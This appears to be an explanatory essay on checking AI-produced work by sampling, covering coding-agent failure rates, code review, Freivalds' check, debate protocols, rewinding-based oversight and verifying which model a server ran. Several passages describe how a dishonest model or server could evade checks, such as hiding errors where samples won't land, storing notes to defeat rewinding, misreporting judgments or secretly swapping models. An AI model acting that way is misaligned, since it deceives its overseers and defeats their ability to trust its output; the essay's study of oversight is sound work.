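*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) provides an unusually direct test of how much 200 passes show about a program's reliability. The researchers gave coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, a task from a 1986 experiment with human programmers. The task was to write a program that takes a set of radar points, evaluates 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The program outputs 241 yes-or-no values, and a single wrong value counts as a failure.

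Ron and colleagues combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts. Twelve attempts produced no usable program, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer in the 200 random tests. The other 48 passed, and the researchers then ran them on the same million random inputs. The table's last column gives the chance that a program with the listed failure rate passes 200 tests.

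| Failures in a million inputs | Programs | Chance of passing 200 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | Practically 100% |
| 10 to 99 | 2 | 98% or more |
| 100 to 1,000 | 18 | 82% to 98% |
| 10,469 | 1 | 12% |

The worst program failed on 1.05% of inputs, so its chance of passing on all 200 sampled inputs was (1 − 0.0105)^200, or about 12%.

The 1.5% limit was correct for all 48 programs. But at least 25 of the 52 programs that ran had errors, and the 200 tests caught only four of them. Most of the other faulty programs failed on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs, which is too rare for a sample of 200 to detect reliably.

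The researchers drew the million inputs evenly from the whole range of possible values, not from real radar data, so the results aren't failure rates in actual use. They also collected only one program from each combination of agent, model and language, so another run could give different counts.

### Checking one program with another

A grader without an oracle might ask a second agent to write the same program, then compare the two programs' outputs on many inputs. Where the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. This is related to *N-version programming*, which chooses each answer by a vote among several independently written programs. Both methods work best when the programs make different mistakes.

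The programs in this experiment often failed on the same inputs. At least two of them failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. There can be that many matching pairs only if 16 of the programs all failed on exactly the same inputs.

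The main cause was a geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that they don't fit.

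Suppose a grader checks one of the 16 programs against one picked at random from the other 47. She has a 15/47, or 32%, chance of picking another of the 16. If both give the same wrong answers, as their shared mistake suggests, she will see no disagreement however many tests she runs.

Using a different company's agent made identical failures only slightly less common. Among the faulty programs, 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed on identical inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems and 55% of pairs written in different programming languages.

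Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs can fail together even if nobody copies anything, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on 4% of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each then fails on 0.04% of all inputs. If they fail independently among the hard inputs, they fail together on one input in 62,500. That is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent across all inputs, which would make them fail together on one input in 6.25 million.

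Ron and colleagues also simulated majority votes for all 17,296 groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They conclude that voting is useful despite the shared mistakes. Much of the improvement comes from outvoting the worst program, since the other 47 averaged 173 failures. Voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

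Disagreement between two programs is therefore much more informative than agreement. The grader can partly make up for this by working out the answers to a few difficult inputs herself. One long, thin triangle might have exposed the circle mistake.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some programs must fail far less often than any of these. Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They calculate that a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

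Such a strict requirement can be reasonable. According to Littlewood and Strigini, even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

If the flight-control system receives ten inputs a second, it must fail on no more than about one input in 360 trillion. Showing this would take about 1,000 trillion tests without a failure, by the rule of three. A thousand modern computers, each running a million tests a second, could in principle finish in under two weeks.

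But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that once extensive simulated testing is feasible, doubts about the oracle and the testing software become more important. If the oracle shares a mistake with the program, the tests will never reveal it. The simulated inputs must also match those of real flights very closely. Suppose real flights produce some situation once in a trillion inputs, and the test software never does. A program that always fails in that situation would fail at 360 times the permitted rate and still pass every test.

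The 1993 paper gives a rule for predicting how long a program that has not failed will keep working. If the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Likewise, a program that has passed 200 tests has about an even chance of passing the next 200. To expect a billion hours without failure from testing alone, the observer would first have to see about a billion hours without failure.

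Removing bugs as they appear doesn't avoid the problem, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the program whose bugs researchers had removed one at a time. Even if the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the flight-control requirement, and finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

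A formal proof may also support the belief that a program has no faults of a certain kind, which is different from estimating how often it fails. But Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

Most software has much lower reliability requirements. If a program is allowed to fail once in 1,000 uses, a few thousand random tests with a good oracle are enough.

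### When an attacker chooses the input

A bound from random tests is guaranteed only if later inputs are drawn in about the same way as the tests, but an attacker can pick the one input that makes the program fail. Suppose a website inserts each customer's name into a database command without checking it first. A name written as a command could then delete the customer list. If one random name in a trillion would do this, a million random tests have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the flaw, while an attacker who suspects it needs only one attempt.

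The grader has a better chance of finding the flaw if she samples parts, because she can draw the function that builds the command even if no ordinary input triggers the flaw. But one such function may be enough to ruin the program, so she again faces the problem of a single fatal error. If she reads 30 of 300 functions at random, she has a 10% chance of drawing the flawed one. She would do better to read every function that handles outside input and have software screen the rest.

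In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) used such a screen on changes that agents and people made to public software projects. The screen searched the added lines for patterns linked to eight kinds of security weakness, such as passwords written directly into the code. It found at least one pattern in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of the people's.

This is weak evidence that the agents' code was safer. Kraishan acknowledges that code matching a pattern may not be exploitable and that the search misses flaws that depend on context. Such searches can also raise many false alarms. An early version of one pattern matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count for the weakness it was meant to find about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it.

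A longer change has more places for a match, just as a longer paragraph has more room for a false claim. Claude Code had the highest share of changes with a match, 9.5%, but its median change was 495 lines, compared with 52 for people.

### Sampling the changes agents write

Teams usually review code one change at a time, so a change is a natural unit to sample. Deciding whether a change was bad is harder. Kraishan followed 26,283 accepted changes for 90 days and looked for *reverts*, in which somebody undoes an earlier change. The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for an agent called Devin. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not clearly differ from people.

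These figures can't be used to rank the agents by skill, because people chose which tasks to give each agent. The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, so newer versions of the agents may do better or worse. Kraishan identified reverts from the wording of later changes to the same file, which misses errors that someone fixed without saying so.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) instead started with bug fixes and worked back to the accepted changes that had led to the bugs. It found no sign that agents' changes carried a higher risk of defects than human ones. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used a third method, looking for new problems in 1,210 accepted bug fixes by agents. It ran an automatic code checker on each project before and after the fix to exclude problems that were already there.

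All three methods depend on defects that a person or a tool has noticed. To bound the share of changes with a serious defect, a team could draw 59 of a year's accepted changes at random and have experienced engineers read each one in full. If they found no serious defects, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the year's changes had a serious defect those engineers would recognize. At an hour per change, this would take one person about a week and a half.

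### How much code people still review

In practice, people review a shrinking share of the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

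These figures imply that human reviewers wrote comments on about two thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

The changes that people review aren't a random sample, so finding few defects in them doesn't bound the defects in the rest. The company could fix this with little extra work by having someone carefully read a random sample of the unreviewed changes each month.

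*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarizes research showing that many AI-written changes in public projects receive no review. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds of review than human code. The paper itself found no extra rounds at its authors' company, although AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

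*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with developers, found no support for the idea that automated reviewers solve the problem of volume. Developers also have to check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid, and 89% said they do. Only 13% used AI to decide which changes to review first, though this may be where a fallible screen is most useful.

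*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes sampling people's understanding as well as their code. An auditor would pick a piece of work at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work.

If a quarter of the work would fail such an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits mainly to detect a widespread loss of understanding, which random sampling can do well. Random audits would probably miss a single badly understood component, so the proposal also lets auditors choose work that looks risky or important.

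### Errors that a team can undo

A team may not need to find every error before release if it can notice failures quickly and restore the old version. Suppose a website handles a million requests a day, and a new version fails on one request in 1,000. The new version has an 82% chance of passing 200 random tests. If the team releases it to everyone, about 1,000 requests will fail on the first day.

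If the team instead sends only 1% of requests to the new version, about ten will fail that day. Even if its monitoring detects only half of failures, the team has a 99% chance of noticing at least one. It can then go back to the old version after about ten failures instead of 1,000.

This gradual release also samples inputs, with the advantage that they come from real use. But it relies on monitoring instead of an oracle, so it catches only failures that somebody can see. People will easily notice a crash, but they may not notice for years that a payroll program underpays everybody by a few cents.

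Besides reverting the code, the team also has to be able to undo the harm it caused. A company can correct an underpayment the following month, but it may never recover salaries that the program paid into strangers' accounts. Restoring the old version also won't retrieve customer data that an attacker has already copied. Bodkin and colleagues give an example from AI research, where a flaw in the code can affect a model during training. Fixing the code doesn't change the trained model, so the company has to train it again, if it notices the flaw at all.

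## Rewriting work so that a few checks expose any error

When work is written in the usual way, a single fatal error is in only one of its n units, so checking b units at random finds it with probability b/n. But some work can be rewritten so that one error affects a large share of the places a checker might look, and then a few random checks are enough.

### Checking a product of matrices

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple example in 1977 involving matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a model multiplies two matrices A and B, each with 20 rows and 20 columns, and reports the product C. Each of C's 400 entries is the sum of 20 products. If only one entry is wrong, recomputing 59 random entries finds it 14.75% of the time, as in the 400-step argument.

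*Freivalds' check* tests the whole product at once:

1. The checker draws a random list t of zeros and ones, with one number for each column.
2. She multiplies B by t, then multiplies A by the result.
3. She multiplies C by t.
4. If C is the correct product, the two results are the same. If they differ, C is wrong.

In a smaller example, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model writes 51 instead of 50. The checker is equally likely to draw any of four lists.

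| Random list t | A × (B × t) | C × t | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Found |

Multiplying C by t adds up the columns of C where t has a one. The wrong entry is in the second column, so it affects the result only when t's second entry is one, which happens half the time.

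If several entries are wrong, their errors can cancel out, but at most half the time. Whatever the other numbers in t are, changing the number for a wrong entry's column from zero to one changes the difference between the two results, in that entry's row, by the size of the error, so the difference can't be zero in both cases. Each round therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, whatever the size of the matrices, and ten independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 1/1,024, or just under 0.1%.

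Zhang and colleagues compared five small checks of this kind with one large check. For their 20-by-20 matrices, the full multiplication takes 15,600 arithmetic operations and five rounds of Freivalds' check take 11,700. Ten rounds would take more operations than redoing the multiplication. But for 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the full multiplication takes about two billion operations and ten rounds take only 60 million.

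As with any sample, the model must deliver its work before the checker draws t. If the model had access to her choice of (1, 0) beforehand, it could put any errors in the second column without being caught.

For the matrices with 20 rows and columns, there are about a million possible lists t, and each gives one comparison. A single wrong entry is 0.25% of the entries in C but makes half of these comparisons fail. The checker only has to compute the comparisons she draws.

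### The PCP theorem

In the 1990s, Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and other computer scientists proved the *PCP theorem* (short for "probabilistically checkable proofs"). It says that a computer can rewrite any formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of random positions, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes after rewriting. If the statement has no proof, anything the producer writes will fail with at least some fixed probability, such as 1/2, and repeating the check makes a false pass as unlikely as the checker wants.

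Rewriting work as the values of a polynomial can spread one change over many places. Any 400 numbers determine a polynomial of degree at most 399 that has those values at 400 given points. Suppose the producer writes down the polynomial's values at 40,000 points. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than 399 points, so changing one of the original numbers changes at least 39,601 of the 40,000 values, or 99%.

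This encoding only makes two different lists easy to tell apart. Checking a proof also requires turning the rule for each step into equations about such polynomials, so that one broken rule shows up in many places. The checker must also test whether the producer wrote down the values of a polynomial, since a dishonest producer might not have.

The rewritten proof is longer than the original and takes extra work to produce, and people can't learn anything from reading it. Modern cryptographic proofs use related ideas, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts their extra work at typically 1,000 times the original computation or more.

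The method needs a formal statement and exact rules for what counts as a valid step, because a computer has to turn them into equations. A Lean proof has both, but Lean's kernel can already check every step, so rewriting is useful mainly to a checker who lacks the computing resources to run the kernel.

An argument in prose has no such rules. A person has to judge whether step 212 follows from step 40. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) treat such judgments as answers from an oracle whose inner workings nobody can see. They explain that the classical results on efficient checking don't carry over to computations that consult an oracle, and cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient method works for all such computations. If the output depends on every answer being right, the checker has to check every answer. The 400-step argument is such a case, so the model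 can't, on its own, rewrite it in a way that lets the reader avoid the b/n limit.

### An opponent who points to the error

A second model may be able to identify which parts of the work the reader should check. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two models generate arguments for opposing answers and a weaker judge evaluates them. If the work forms a tree of claims, the judge only has to follow one disputed branch.

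Suppose a model misreads one €500 invoice as €1,500 and reports that 1,024 invoices add up to €513,000 instead of €512,000. An opponent disputes the total, so the model must state separate totals for the first 512 invoices and the last 512. These have to add up to €513,000, so at least one of them is false, and the opponent disputes a false one. The model splits that half in the same way, and after ten rounds only one invoice is left. The judge checks it and sees €500, not the €1,500 the model claimed. With random sampling, she would have to check 973 invoices for a 95% chance of finding the same error.

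An argument works the same way if each claim rests on two smaller ones. The opponent can dispute either smaller claim or the inference that joins them. If it disputes the inference, the judge checks that inference and the debate ends. An argument of 1,024 steps takes about ten rounds, and one of 400 steps about nine. The reader in the running example would spend ten minutes checking the step where the debate ends, plus the time it takes to follow the debate. Random checks would take 63 hours to give a 95% chance of finding a single fatal step.

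This saving depends on the opponent and the judge. If the opponent has an 80% chance of finding the fatal step and the judge has a 90% chance of recognizing it, they catch it 72% of the time. If the opponent finds nothing, that is only as informative as its record on similar arguments. If the argument is sound, an opponent playing to win will choose the step most likely to confuse the judge. A judge who wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary correct steps may reject many more of the steps chosen this way.

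Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that, with ideal debaters, an efficient judge can settle any question a computer could answer using a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take far too long to run (DEBATE = PSPACE). Unlike the corresponding theorem for a single model, this result still holds when the computation consults an oracle such as human judgment.

The debaters in that result have unlimited computing power. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed this assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocols an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more.

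### When the opponent can't find the flaw

A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that its opponent can't find the false one, even if the opponent knows there must be one. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. This can't happen with the invoices, because the opponent can add up the numbers in each half. But in a long mathematical argument, finding the false lemma may be harder than knowing the theorem is wrong.

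*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the opponent estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of finding the flaw. The first model must then choose a subclaim and argue that the opponent's estimate for it is too high or too low. If an argument rests on ten subclaims, and the opponent gives each a 93% chance and treats them as independent, the whole argument has only a 48% chance of being right. If a dishonest model also can't tell which subclaim is false, it will struggle to show that any particular estimate is wrong. According to the paper, this mitigates the problem, but the method has limitations.

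Chen and colleagues' more basic objection is that debate needs two models with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. Irving, Christiano and Amodei themselves noted that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If the models share a misconception, neither will dispute it.

Chen and colleagues therefore returned to a single model that nobody has to trust. Their main method requires the computation to be *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If the output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the model's claimed answers must be wrong, so about 3/ε random checks will find a wrong answer with 95% probability. The rest of the protocol checks that the model used the claimed answers correctly in its calculation.

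*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes this more efficient. The model computes a long encoding of its claimed answers and its calculation but doesn't send it. The checker asks for the value at one position, restores the model to a saved state from before the question, and asks for the value at another. Because the restored model has no record of the earlier question, it can't adjust its replies to fit one another. The method fails if the model can store notes somewhere the checker doesn't also restore.

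In their test, the oracle was an image classifier. The checker consulted it about 76 times, whereas running the largest computation directly would have taken 67 million consultations. The chance of accepting a wrong output was below one in a trillion. By the formula for a clean sample, 76 checks can achieve this only if about 30% of the answers would have to be wrong to change the output. Most conclusions would change with fewer wrong answers. The checker saved time only when the computation consulted the oracle more than about seven million times.

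Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes can overturn isn't worth much. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless answers, but it doesn't make the 400-step argument robust enough to check by sampling. However many people judge each step, a dishonest model only has to misreport slightly more than half of the judgments on one step, or about one in 800 of all judgments. By the rule of three, the checker would need about 2,400 random checks to catch the misreporting, six times the number of steps.

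### Experiments with debate

Recent experiments test whether arguments help a weaker judge, but they don't have the judge follow a tree of claims down to one step. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a problem and argued for its answer. A critic, a copy of the same model, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. For comparison, the judge also heard the first model argue without a critic.

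The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
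| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance. In the other three pairings, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed about the same. The gain in the first row was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking after receiving a critique. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough for problems like these.

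*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared human and AI judges on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the human judges, but its effect on the models was mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Language models may therefore be poor substitutes for human judges in such experiments.

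Debate may also help less as models improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. At a fixed gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees, debate succeeded most often, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

### Checking which model gave an answer

Companies that sell access to a large model could save money by secretly running a cheaper one. A customer usually can't repeat the computation to find out. Anchuri and colleagues designed a random check for this situation:

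1. Someone the customer trusts publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the correct model's weights.
2. The company's server answers the question and sends a fingerprint of all the values that the model's artificial neurons took along the way. It can't change these values afterward without the customer noticing.
3. The customer draws a random path through the network, from an output neuron back to the input, with one neuron in each layer.
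4. The server reveals the values and weights needed to recompute each neuron on the path, and the customer checks that they match.

Switching models already changes values in many places, so nobody has to encode the computation here. The differences appear mostly in the later layers. A check of one random neuron could easily miss them, but a path passes through every layer, including the later ones.

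Anchuri and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design but different training, and found a measurable mismatch on all 176,100 random paths they checked. They also found mismatches in every test of Llama-2-7B against its chat version, which has very similar weights. They then tried to forge values that would fit the correct weights, but none of about 3.5 million paths through forged runs of the chat model came close to passing.

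The table compares the method with zkLLM, a system from 2024 that proves the whole computation, for Llama-2-7B.

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Server's time to prepare the proof | 5.8 milliseconds | 388 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 3.4 MB | 0.18 MB |
| Customer's time to check it | 12 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |

Newer systems for full proofs are faster than zkLLM, and a full proof has the advantage of covering every step.

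The random path gives much weaker protection against a server that tampers with the computation instead of switching models. If the server alters one neuron in a layer of N, one random path finds it with probability at most 1/N, which is the b/n limit again. Llama-2-7B's layers are 4,096 neurons wide, so the chance is about 0.02%, and the customer would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of detection. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary tampering with language models as an open problem. They argue that weak checks can still deter a company that cheats routinely. If each check had only a 1% chance of exposing the cheaper model, 299 checks would expose it with 95% probability.

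In *TensorCommitments* (2026), the server instead encodes the neurons' values as a polynomial, commits to that polynomial, and proves its value at points the customer chooses.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a method that works like a debate. Two servers run the same model, and the customer assumes that at least one is honest. If their answers differ, the servers repeatedly halve the computation until they find a small step they disagree on, and the customer checks that step. With seven billion steps, this would take only about 33 rounds. Arbitrum and Optimism, which process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, already settle disputes this way. The final step is arithmetic, so the customer is much less likely to misjudge it than a step in a prose argument. But the check can only establish that the promised model gave the answer, and that answer may still be wrong.
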